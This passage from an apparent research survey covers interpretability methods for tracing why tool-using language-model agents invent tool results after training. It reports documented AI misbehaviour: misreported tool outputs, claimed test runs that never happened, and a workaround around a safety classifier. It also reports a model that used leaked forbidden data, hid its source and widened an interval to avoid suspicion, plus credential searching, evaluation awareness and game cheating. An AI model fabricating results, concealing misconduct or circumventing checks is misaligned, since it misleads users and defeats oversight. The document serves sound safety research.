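This rate rose during training under the weak grader and fell under the strict one. The models started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same kind of task, so the grader probably caused the difference. Yin and colleagues saw failures on their no-tool test rise even when reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics. Together, the two results suggest that what training rewards matters more than whether it uses reinforcement learning.

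To look for an internal cause, the team compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests. Like the o3-mini model, the fine-tuned version confidently answered more of the questions that required tools it didn't have. Fine-tuning also increased the activity of several features, including a "deception" feature that is active in conversations where one character lies to another. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model answer more of these questions, and only one other feature had a larger effect. Strengthening the toxic persona feature did not make the model answer more of them.

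The deception feature is a good candidate for further study, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues do not report trying to weaken it in the model that had learned to cheat, so that model's extra answers may not depend on it. They looked for features only in GPT-4o, which had learned to cheat by imitation, not in the model trained by reinforcement learning. The test also counts any confident answer, whether or not the model claims to have used a tool.

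Ranking features by how much they increased would miss the weakened missing-data feature in the warehouse example. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features that had decreased most. Strengthening some of them made the malicious models behave well again. But weakening many of these features in the original model did little to make it malicious, so losing one of them is probably not enough to cause the behaviour. If fabrication works similarly, researchers might be able to suppress it by strengthening a feature whose loss did not cause it.

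*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control so that changes due only to the topic of the training data cancel out. It then ranks the 200 features with the largest remaining increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. For a tool-using agent, an equivalent control would be a second copy trained on the same tools and tasks, but with examples that report failed calls honestly.

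### The same vector in two checkpoints

Studies of tool choice show how steering vectors can differ before and after instruction training. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations just before it wrote a tool's name, using a few requests for each tool. They call this average a tool vector. The activation for a new request is usually closest to the vector of the tool that the request needs. Adding the difference between two tool vectors can switch the model from one tool to the other.

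The table compares pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The first two results columns use a standard function-calling benchmark. The last column uses a list of 15 made-up tools and gives the share of attempts in which steering switched the call to the intended tool.

| Model | Writes the right tool | Right tool readable from activations | Steering succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 3% | 75% | 48% |
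| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 92% | 74% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B, pretrained | 5% | 61% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 95% | 66% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 10% | 82% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 90% | 53% | 81% |

The pretrained models' activations identified the right tool about as well as the tuned models' did, or better, but the pretrained models rarely wrote its name. Giving Gemma the opening of the tool call did not solve this. Instruction training seems to have taught the models to act on information they already had from pretraining.

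That conclusion needs some caution because a small text encoder that saw only the user's request identified the right tool 81% of the time, so the activations may only reflect what the request is about. The steering rates also use a loose criterion, which counts a switch even when only the beginning of the tool's name matches. For the tuned Gemma 3 4B, the rate falls from 83% to 56% when the whole name has to match.

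Wu and colleagues also used each checkpoint's tool vectors to identify the right tool from the other's activations. At one middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, the tuned model's vectors identified the right tool for 55% of requests in the pretrained model, compared with 60% for the pretrained model's own vectors and 20% for guessing. In the last layer, the figures were 31% and 57%, so the two checkpoints were much less alike there. These results depended on giving both models the same prompt format. When each model used its own format, the vectors transferred much less well, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for an effect of training.

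Similarity also depends on the model family. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) extracted an analogy-making vector from pretrained models and from their instruction-tuned versions. The cosine similarity between the two vectors reached more than 0.93 in Qwen models but stayed below 0.66 in Gemma models, even at the best-matching pair of layers. The behaviour was the same in both families, so a low similarity for a fabrication vector would be hard to interpret without the similarity for an unrelated behaviour in the same two checkpoints.

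Small samples lower the similarity further. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 examples of the same behaviour. In most of its 36 datasets, about 150 examples were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95. Sethi and colleagues found that 8.1% of empty results led to misleading replies. At that rate, a model would need about 1,850 empty results to produce 150 misleading replies. The starting checkpoint presumably fabricates less, so it would need even more.

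Even reliable steering vectors can be hard to compare. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors for the same task from different random starting points and found that effective vectors could point in quite different directions, so low similarity doesn't prove that two checkpoints produce a behaviour in different ways. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors from different datasets in a Qwen model, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour, so moderate similarity doesn't guarantee a shared effect either.

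Swapping the vectors between models is a more direct test, because it measures their effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between related models. Vectors from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the pretrained version 28% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. To study fabrication, researchers could add the tuned model's vector to the starting checkpoint on failed tool calls. If the starting checkpoint began to invent results, that would suggest its later layers were already able to turn the vector into a fabrication.

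Researchers can also intervene during training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites a 2025 study of persona representations and their use to control a model's character traits during fine-tuning. If holding a fabrication vector steady while an agent trains kept its fabrication rate from rising, that would be much better evidence of a cause than finding similar vectors in two finished checkpoints.

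### What a fabrication vector might contain

A vector that separates fabricated replies from honest ones will also capture every other difference between them. Suppose researchers give an agent the same empty result from a stock lookup many times, then subtract the average activation for honest replies from the average for invented figures. The invented replies are confident and contain a number, while the honest ones apologise, so the vector may represent confidence. If the researchers instead compare invented figures with real ones, both kinds of reply are confident, but the tool results differ. A vector that works in both comparisons would be more convincing than one derived from either alone.

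The vector can also reflect the prompt format. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that the text around a task, such as the instructions and tool list, gives a model a strong tendency to call a tool before the details of the request have any effect. A steering vector might change that tendency without affecting honesty.

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests two steering methods and three training methods for reducing tool errors on six versions of the same tools. In the paper, "hallucination" means wrong tools and invalid arguments, not invented results. One of the steering methods, LinSteer, adds vectors made from activation differences. The other, PRISMS (Ke and colleagues), steers only when a detector predicts an error. The table gives error rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

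| Method | Original tools | Correct tool replaced by a renamed equivalent | Average of all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.8% | 50.4% | 41.4% |
| LinSteer | 16.8% | 54.2% | 42.4% |
| PRISMS | 15.8% | 53.3% | 41.7% |

Both methods helped with the tools that Qi and colleagues had tuned them on but made results worse when the correct tool had a new name. The team concludes that such methods move errors around instead of reducing them. The increases are small in the overall average, which gives five altered versions of the tools the same weight as the original, so the safer conclusion is that steering brought no general improvement.

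Qi and colleagues think the methods reinforce habits the models already have. When they removed the list of tools and asked for a call ten times, six models named their favourite tool in 61–78% of attempts on average. Errors were much more common when the correct tool was not the favourite, and all the methods together made these preferences slightly stronger. If a vector reduces invented stock figures in one warehouse system, researchers should therefore test it on systems with different tool names and ways of reporting a failure before treating it as a vector for fabrication.

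Steering with an averaged vector can also fail even when a suitable direction exists. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared vectors computed from averaged activations with vectors trained to produce the same nine behaviours. On a scale where 0 is the unsteered model, the trained vectors scored 0.68 and the best averaged ones scored 0.17. If an averaged vector for fabrication has no effect, a trained one might still work.

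Successful steering, however, doesn't show that a model normally uses the direction. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), the vector that best controlled tool calls was nearly at right angles to the model's own activations when it called a tool without steering. The vector may have worked by pushing the model into a state it does not usually enter. The angle alone cannot show whether this happened, because an activation combines many features and any one of them may account for only a small part of it.

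Wu and colleagues ran a better test of whether the model normally uses the steering direction. They took two requests that call for different tools and copied part of the second request's activation into the model while it processed the first. Copying only the part along the steering direction had 30–84% of the effect of copying the whole difference, across the layers where the whole difference mattered. The copied amounts came from the model's own activity, so this is good evidence that it uses the direction when it chooses a tool. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) also goes beyond adding a vector. It changes the activation's component along the vector to test whether the decision to call a tool depends on that component.

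The same idea would work across checkpoints. When a tool call fails, researchers could replace the tuned model's component along a fabrication vector with the starting checkpoint's, as the study of narrow fine-tuning did for the training subject. If the tuned model then invented fewer results but still reported real stock levels correctly, the change training made along that direction would be part of the cause of the fabrication.

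## Developers' internal evidence from production models

Outside researchers can compare published checkpoints of open models, but only the developer of a frontier model can inspect its intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic describes some of its findings in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The 2026 cards contain internal analyses of fabrication and comparisons of checkpoints. However, each fabrication case discussed here comes from a single version of a model, and the checkpoint comparisons concern other behaviours or honesty in general.

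### A misreported tool result in Claude Opus 4.6

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. It usually claimed that the tool had returned the expected result. In one example from the system card, the answer to a mathematics problem was 491. The tool returned 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

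Anthropic first found SAE features related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model meant to deceive. The researchers then built an attribution graph, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study described earlier, to trace how features at earlier tokens and layers contribute to an output. These graphs use crosscoders that connect the layers of one model rather than two checkpoints.

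The graph showed two competing influences. A feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool result, favoured 492. The stronger influence came from the user's message, where the model had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. There, a feature for numbers ending in 91 favoured 491. Anthropic concludes that the model was drawing on its own earlier calculation and did not intend to deceive anyone.

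The third method was an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe the content of an activation in words. Just after the model wrote "491", the oracle described an assistant about to complete a deceptive response. Deception features were also active after the false report. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic infers that the model recognised the misreport after making it.

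This inference is less certain than the explanation of where 491 came from, because by that point the transcript contained both the tool's result of 492 and a claim that the tool had returned 491. The activations might only reflect that contradiction. Researchers could test this by presenting the same transcript as another assistant's work and checking whether the deception features respond in the same way.

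The case also differs from the warehouse agent's 212 units because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem but not a stock level. A similar conflict could arise if the user mentioned last week's stock and the model repeated that figure as the tool's result. The analysis covers only one model, so it does not show whether an earlier checkpoint would have reported 492.

### Invented images and simulations

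Anthropic later renamed its activation oracles "activation verbalizers". More recent cards use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which contains such a verbalizer. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave an NLA to a Claude-based investigator and told it to look for conflicts between a model's internal representations and its stated reasoning. In one transcript, a placeholder had replaced an image, but the model described the image in detail. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned fabrication.

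The closest match to a fabricated action comes from an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1. In a coding session where it could not run code, the model wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game, then told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". According to Anthropic, the NLA's descriptions at the tokens of that claim included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

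If these descriptions are accurate, both models had the information they needed to reply honestly. That would fit Sethi and colleagues' finding that a model can classify a failed retrieval correctly when the prompt asks it to. To reduce fabrication, training might then have to change how the model uses information it already has.

But Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In the game example, the transcript showed that no simulation had run, so the NLA may have described a fact from the context that didn't affect the reply. A useful control would be a session in which the model ran the simulation and reported the same result.

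The search method also favoured cases in which the model seemed to know it was fabricating. Anthropic applied the NLA mostly to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and the investigator looked for internal content that the model had left unsaid. A fabrication with no internal sign of awareness would not have stood out. These examples therefore can't show what share of fabrications a model recognises as false, or whether training changed that share.

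### Labels such as "concealment"

A "concealment" feature can be active because the model is hiding something, reading about secrecy, or writing a story about a thief. When Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview, it discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature was active for reasons like the last two.

Even when a feature's label fits the model's action, it may not reveal the motive. In one episode, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan. However, the activation verbalizer's output indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around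 a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

Another episode, involving an earlier version of the same model, provides better evidence of intent. The model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer by accident. The model then submitted the leaked value without disclosing the source. It also widened the confidence interval, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at various points after the leak, but no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query. The purpose of the cover-up is clear from the model's written reasoning, and the features mainly help to show that the query was a mistake.

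Steering results make the labels even harder to interpret. Anthropic tested an "unsafe and risky code" feature on a transcript in which Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials. Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered that approach, but strengthening it did too, because the model treated the search as dangerous and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

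A "concealment" feature that becomes more active during training could mean that the model has become more deceptive or better at noticing deception. If the feature helps the model notice and avoid deception, removing it might even increase fabrication.

### Comparisons during post-training

The Opus 4.6 card contains the comparison most relevant to honesty. Anthropic manually inspected the SAE features whose activations had risen or fallen most between several post-training checkpoints. Features for uncertainty, misinformation and factual accuracy became more active in training environments and evaluations that test whether the model is honest when it doesn't know an answer. Developers would hope to see this change, but the published examples show what the features respond to, not how much their activations increased. The card also doesn't report a steering test for this comparison.

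Opus 4.6 still misreported its own work despite the increase in these features. According to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card, the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done in 0.59% of reinforcement learning (RL) episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, in environments that the models shared. These figures compare separate training runs, so they do not show whether RL increases such claims.

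According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had filtered the prompts in the missing-tool test described earlier for cases where Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. This raised Opus 4.6's failure rate, so its worse result than Opus 4.5's is poor evidence that honesty declined between the two releases. Researchers should not look for an internal cause of that decline without a fairer test.

Anthropic reports that the same kind of feature comparison found a dramatic increase in Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness on alignment tests. A checkpoint that recognises tests more often might fabricate less in them than in ordinary use, so a lower measured rate of fabrication would not necessarily mean that the tendency had weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed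 suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model.

Monitoring during RL could make the comparison more continuous. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled training transcripts and recorded the highest activation of features related to deception, reward hacking and other concerns. The system flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted them into groups, and researchers reviewed the most worrying ones.

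In one flagged episode, a task required the model to delete files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active as it considered this plan. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. Rewarding a model for a result it internally represents as invented might carry a similar risk.

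By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic was running probes on every RL transcript for most of post-training. These transcripts come from successive versions of the model, so the probe records could show when a signal for dishonesty began to rise. However, the published findings on fabrication cover individual episodes, not a trend over training.

### Mythos Preview and its pretrained model

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its pretrained model on transcripts that contained misaligned actions. The researchers cut each transcript just before the action and had both models continue it. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the post-trained model, while deception or concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common.

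There is no separate figure for invented results, but if they behave like the other forms of deception in this test, post-training may have reduced a tendency the pretrained model already had. The test also has two opposing biases. The transcripts came from post-trained models that went on to misbehave, which tends to raise the post-trained model's measured rate. The text before the cut may contain hints of misconduct that the pretrained model continues, which would raise its own rate. Anthropic acknowledges this second problem and adds that a pretrained model's natural behaviour in an agent's conversation is hard to define.

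The search for an internal explanation had little success. In a related comparison on identical text, emotion vectors were mostly similar in the two models, while vectors for careful and rigorous personas were more active after post-training. But the effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training. Anthropic also found no clear relationship between how strongly a feature affected behaviour and how much its activation had shifted. Ranking features by how much their activation increased, as several of the studies above did, might therefore miss those that most affect behaviour.

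Anthropic had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour. It traced some of the behaviour to training examples that had reinforced very similar actions. The researchers suggest that at least some of the changes are due to these examples rather than to a general internal mechanism.

Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24, then answered 48. Anthropic found that the reward label for this problem was wrong, so training had favoured 48. An attribution graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. This analysis does not compare checkpoints, but it shows how training records and internal analysis can together link a false answer to a faulty reward and an internal feature. Developers could look for a similar link by searching for rewarded episodes in which an agent reported a result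 that no tool had returned.

### Dictionaries trained on one snapshot

The SAEs for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came from a single post-training snapshot. If training removed a feature before that snapshot, the SAEs may not include it.

Suppose the dictionary contains only the missing-data feature (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the number feature (0, 0, 1) from the warehouse example. An earlier checkpoint also has a feature for asking the user to check the stock, with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and strength 1. This changes the activation on the empty payload from (3, 4, 2) to (3.8, 3.4, 2). The SAE still assigns strength 5 to the missing-data feature and 2 to the number feature, and the remaining (0.8, −0.6, 0) becomes reconstruction error. Comparing feature strengths would not show that training removed a feature that could have led to an honest reply.

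Anthropic checked that the Opus 4.6 SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. This is good evidence that the SAE works for most activations, but a rare missing feature would hardly affect the average. In the example, the squared error is 1 out of a total of 30, or about 3%. An error of that size on one token in a thousand would add only about 0.003 percentage points to the average error.

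A feature can also seem to grow because its direction has changed. If the missing-data feature had direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 5 in the earlier checkpoint, projecting it onto the later dictionary's direction would give 5 × 0.6 = 3. The feature would appear to rise from 3 to 5 during training, although both checkpoints represented missing data equally strongly.

The activation oracle has a related weakness, because Anthropic trained it to explain activations from one early snapshot and then used it on later ones. Its explanations still seemed relevant and useful, but they could have omitted something the model learned later. Training a new SAE on each of the two checkpoints being compared, or a crosscoder on both, would make such features more likely to appear.

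### Unique access and selected cases

Anthropic can examine training data, rewards and activations that outside researchers never see. That access let it trace the wrong triangle answer to a faulty label. The cards also include unfavourable results, such as the finding that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. This makes them more credible than if they included only successes, but Anthropic still decides which cases to publish.

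For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was accurate but expressed reservations about the selection of material, noting for example that the draft did not list some known gaps in the behavioural tests. Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions. A review by the company's own model is not an independent audit, and it cannot establish how representative the fabrication examples are.

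Missing training details further limit the conclusions. *Behold Mythos!* lists the architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary for the 5.2 models and those in earlier cards. When a card refers only to an "early snapshot", readers cannot tell whether the snapshot came before or after a particular kind of RL, so even a clear difference between two such snapshots would be hard to attribute to one training stage.

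Outside testing addresses only part of this problem. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Behavioural tests can measure how often a model invents results, but repeating the analysis of the misreported 491 would require access to Opus 4.6's activations and the tools trained on them. Without that access, outsiders can still try the same methods on open models that misreport tool results. This would test the methods but not Anthropic's findings about Claude.

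## What a difference between checkpoints can establish about causes

Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature that contributes to the tuned warehouse agent but not to its starting checkpoint. A researcher would need separate evidence to show that the feature predicts invented stock figures, that it helps produce them, and that a particular reward taught the agent to invent them.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

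| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Difference: the feature differs between the checkpoints | Activations from both checkpoints on the same text, with a check that the method did not create the difference |
| Prediction: the feature predicts fabrication | Higher activation before invented answers than before honest ones, on failures that played no part in choosing the feature |
| Contribution: the feature helps produce fabrication | Less fabrication after removing the feature and more after adding it, compared with similar changes to other features |
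| Training cause: a particular environment or reward raised the fabrication rate | Training runs that start from one checkpoint and differ only in that environment or reward, repeated with several random seeds |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about model internals using Judea Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In their example, if a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal on the tested prompts. The same change may not work on new kinds of prompts, and the model may have other ways of refusing.

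A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the agent would have told this user about the empty result if the feature had been inactive. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with the feature removed to see what that edit does there. They need a broader account of how the model works to extend the finding to other prompts.

If a feature differs between checkpoints or predicts fabrication, that is only an association. Researchers have to intervene on activations to show that the feature contributes to fabrication, and on training to show what in training caused it. They can establish either without the other. For example, matched training runs could show that a reward caused fabrication even if nobody found a feature for it. Crosscoders mostly provide evidence of differences, and Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their own comparisons as a first step that must be followed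 by rigorous validation.

### What else can differ between two checkpoints

A pretrained model may not understand the tool format. On 100 test prompts, the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B that Shportko and colleagues studied never named a correct tool. When they passed its activations through their crosscoders, it sometimes named a suitable tool in prose, but it never wrote a call in the required format. They did not search for the prompt that worked best. A low fabrication rate in such a model would be weak evidence that it is honest. A fairer comparison would start from a checkpoint that already calls tools reliably. Researchers could also write the call themselves and let both models continue from the result.

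If both checkpoints read the same transcript, any difference in their activations comes from their weights. But the transcript may contain phrases that one checkpoint would never write, so its activations may not reflect what it does in use. If each checkpoint writes its own transcript, the behaviour is natural, but the different wording also affects the activations. A reasonable compromise is to give both the same transcript up to the end of the tool result, compare their activations there, and then let each write its own reply.

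Gerson and Aditya used a similar method to study why OpenAI's o3 and other models cheat at games. They took a recorded session and had o3 continue it 20 times from just before one of its actions and 20 times from just after. They measured the action's effect as the difference in how often o3 then cheated. In one session, the action with the largest effect was a failed attempt to read the code that controlled the opponent. They resampled only four o3 sessions, but the method needs no access to a model's internals.

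They also had each model read the game's code and play a practice game first. Otherwise, one model might have cheated more only because it had noticed the loophole or realised how strong the opponent was. Similarly, the tuned warehouse agent might invent a figure because it overlooked the `null`, or because it noticed the `null` and answered anyway. To find out which, researchers could ask the model about the tool result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question does not affect the reply under study.

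The comparison also needs to expose both checkpoints to the same faults. Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault affected how an agent failed more than the choice of model did. Training might lead an agent to write more ambitious queries, which return truncated data more often. Its fabrication rate could then change even if it handled each kind of failure as before.

A crosscoder can learn features only for what appears in its training data. Shi and colleagues used reasoning traces and general text, which probably contain few failed tool calls. A feature that is active only after an empty result would probably end up in the reconstruction error, so failing to find a tuned-only feature would not be evidence that training created none. The data should include failed and working calls in the same format, with replies from both checkpoints.

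Several training stages may separate the two checkpoints, and a feature that differs could come from any of them. Comparing consecutive checkpoints narrows this down, but a stage's effect may depend on an earlier stage. For example, supervised training might teach an agent to write confident answers, which reinforcement learning later rewards.

One training run cannot show how the result would change with another random seed, which affects details such as the order of the tasks and the attempts the model makes. Suppose one run with a suspect reward ends with a fabrication rate of 60%, and one run without it ends at 45%. If a second pair of runs gave 44% with the reward and 61% without it, the two pairs together would show no sign of an effect. Testing more prompts does not solve this problem, because a thousand prompts would measure the first model's rate to within about three percentage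 points but would not measure how much the rate varies between models trained the same way.

### A proposed experiment

The following experiment would test whether rewarding a model for answering confidently when a tool fails silently causes fabrication, and whether this effect occurs partly through a feature that training created. All the results are invented.

The researchers start with an open model that already calls tools well and train copies of it with reinforcement learning (RL) under four conditions, with five seeds for each. All copies train on the same tasks with working tools and are rewarded for correct answers. In three of the conditions, the copies also train on the same additional tasks in which a tool fails silently, returning a status of "ok" but no usable data. These three conditions differ only in the reward given after such failures.

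| Training condition | Reward after a silent failure | Fabrication on new silent failures (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint, no training | – | 15% |
| Working tools only | – | 25% |
| Failures, neutral reward | The same for every reply | 22% |
| Failures, honest reward | Only for reporting the failure | 5% |
| Failures, confident reward | Only for a confident answer | 60% |

GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, so when every reply earns the same reward, as in the neutral condition, these tasks don't push the model in any direction. Comparing the confident condition with the neutral one therefore gives the effect of rewarding confident answers, which is 38 percentage points. Comparing it with the honest condition would give 55 points, but 17 of those would come from training the comparison models to be honest. The rise from 15% to 25% with working tools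 alone would be an effect of ordinary RL, similar to the one Yin and colleagues saw after training on mathematics.

The working-tool tasks should cover many subjects, including some unrelated to business data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed that training on a narrow subject leaves traces of that subject throughout a model. A crosscoder could find these traces instead of the change of interest.

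Each request in the test set comes in three versions, in which the tool returns the correct figure, returns an error message, or fails silently. The rest of the design can follow Sethi and colleagues. In their experiment, retrying the forced call never helped, and all the data were fictional, so a model could not answer from memory. They sorted replies into honest reports, refusals with a false excuse, answers with a warning, and fabrications. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole business areas rather than single requests, because requests within an area shared a tool and a template. The new experiment should also resample whole areas, and it should keep some areas out of training.

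The version with a working tool would show whether a model had simply become suspicious of all tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing had gone wrong, so the 58.8% figure alone would make them look much better at noticing silent faults than they are.

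Next, the researchers train one crosscoder on the starting checkpoint and tuned models from all four conditions, so that each feature has the same number in every model. They look for features that the confident-reward models have and the others lack, and use latent scaling on the failed calls to discard false candidates. Suppose one candidate remains, and at the last token of the tool result it is more active before fabrications than before honest reports, including in business areas the researchers had set aside. These results would support the claims of difference and prediction.

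To test whether the candidate feature contributes to fabrication, the researchers remove it from a confident-reward model and add it to the starting checkpoint at the strength it normally has in the tuned model. They do the same with randomly chosen features that are about as active on the same tokens.

| Model and change | Fabrication on silent failures (invented) | Correct answers with working tools (invented) |
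|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, unchanged | 60% | 94% |
| Tuned model, candidate removed | 42% | 93% |
| Tuned model, random feature removed | 58% | 93% |
| Starting checkpoint, unchanged | 15% | 90% |
| Starting checkpoint, candidate added | 27% | 89% |
| Starting checkpoint, random feature added | 16% | 89% |

Training raised the fabrication rate from 15% to 60%, or 45 points, and removing the candidate feature lowered it to 42%, or 18 points. The feature accounts for 18/45, or 40%, of the rise. Removing a random feature lowered the rate by 2 points, so about 16 points, or 36% of the rise, are specific to the candidate. The last column is one control for general capability, because a model too damaged to answer anything would also fabricate less. The researchers should also add a standard benchmark unrelated to tools.

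The 40% is a rough estimate. If the test set had 400 silent failures, sampling error alone would give a range of about 11 to 25 points for the 18-point fall, and 25% to 55% for the 40% share. Allowing for differences between seeds would widen both ranges.

Shares for different features also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose two features could each cause the whole rise alone. Removing only one would change nothing, because the other would still cause the whole rise. Each would therefore have a share of 0%, even though removing both would undo the rise. If the rise instead required both features, removing either would undo all of it, so each would have a share of 100% and the total would be 200%.

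Adding the candidate feature to the starting checkpoint raised fabrication by 12 points, or 27% of the rise. This figure need not match the 40%, because training may also have changed how later layers respond to the feature. Even if adding it had had no effect, the feature might still contribute to fabrication in the tuned model, but only together with other changes.

The researchers should also check what the agent did instead of fabricating. Removing the feature made the agent more truthful if honest reports account for the 18-point drop. But if the agent gave false excuses instead, such as claiming it has no access to stock data, it would mislead users just as often. Li and Li make the same point about tool decisions, where stopping one error can lead to another.

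How researchers remove the feature also matters. When Shportko and colleagues replaced their RL model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, without steering, the model's average tool score rose from 19% to 50.1%. Ablating the feature within the reconstruction would therefore mix the effect of the reconstruction with the effect of removing the feature. Subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation avoids this.

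### Objections to evidence from interventions

Several recent papers argue that experiments like this one prove less than they seem to. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, complain that interpretability researchers often report that an intervention worked without stating the assumptions that would make it evidence for a particular mechanism. They summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification." They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined in full. They also reported none in a further thirty, but the two people who assessed those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text.

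Their argument does not depend on the count. The 40% share, for instance, depends on the assumption that the crosscoder's feature corresponds to something the model itself uses. Lin and Liu cite evidence that about a third of the features in a large SAE are missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so the share may depend on the size of the dictionary. Repeating the ablation with a crosscoder of a different size would test this assumption.

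Another assumption is that an intervention works through the same pathway as the model's ordinary behaviour. Makelov and colleagues challenged it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which studies activation patching, or copying part of a model's activation from one input to another. Their argument can be adapted to a toy layer with three neurons:

- The first is 1 when data is missing, but no later layer reads it.
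- The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but later layers would count it twice towards an honest report.
- The third is 1 when data is missing, and later layers count it once towards an honest report.

An empty result gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an honest-report score of 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. A result with a figure gives (0, 0, 0) and a score of 0. If a researcher copies only the part along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the first case to the second, this adds about (0.5, 0.5, 0) and raises the score to 2 × 0.5 = 1. The patch has the full effect of missing data, but it works through the second neuron, which the model never uses. The third neuron, which normally raises the score, stays at 0.

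Makelov and colleagues also propose detecting such cases by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patching again. Here that leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both cases, so the effect disappears. If it had remained, that would have been evidence against an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The disagreement is partly about how often interventions use dormant pathways in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This shift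 can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that produce the expected behaviour.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers could switch the pathways off to see which interventions relied on them. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to produce a chosen change in the output. On a pronoun task, most kinds of planted pathway supplied more than half of the effect in 81–100% of successful DAS interventions.

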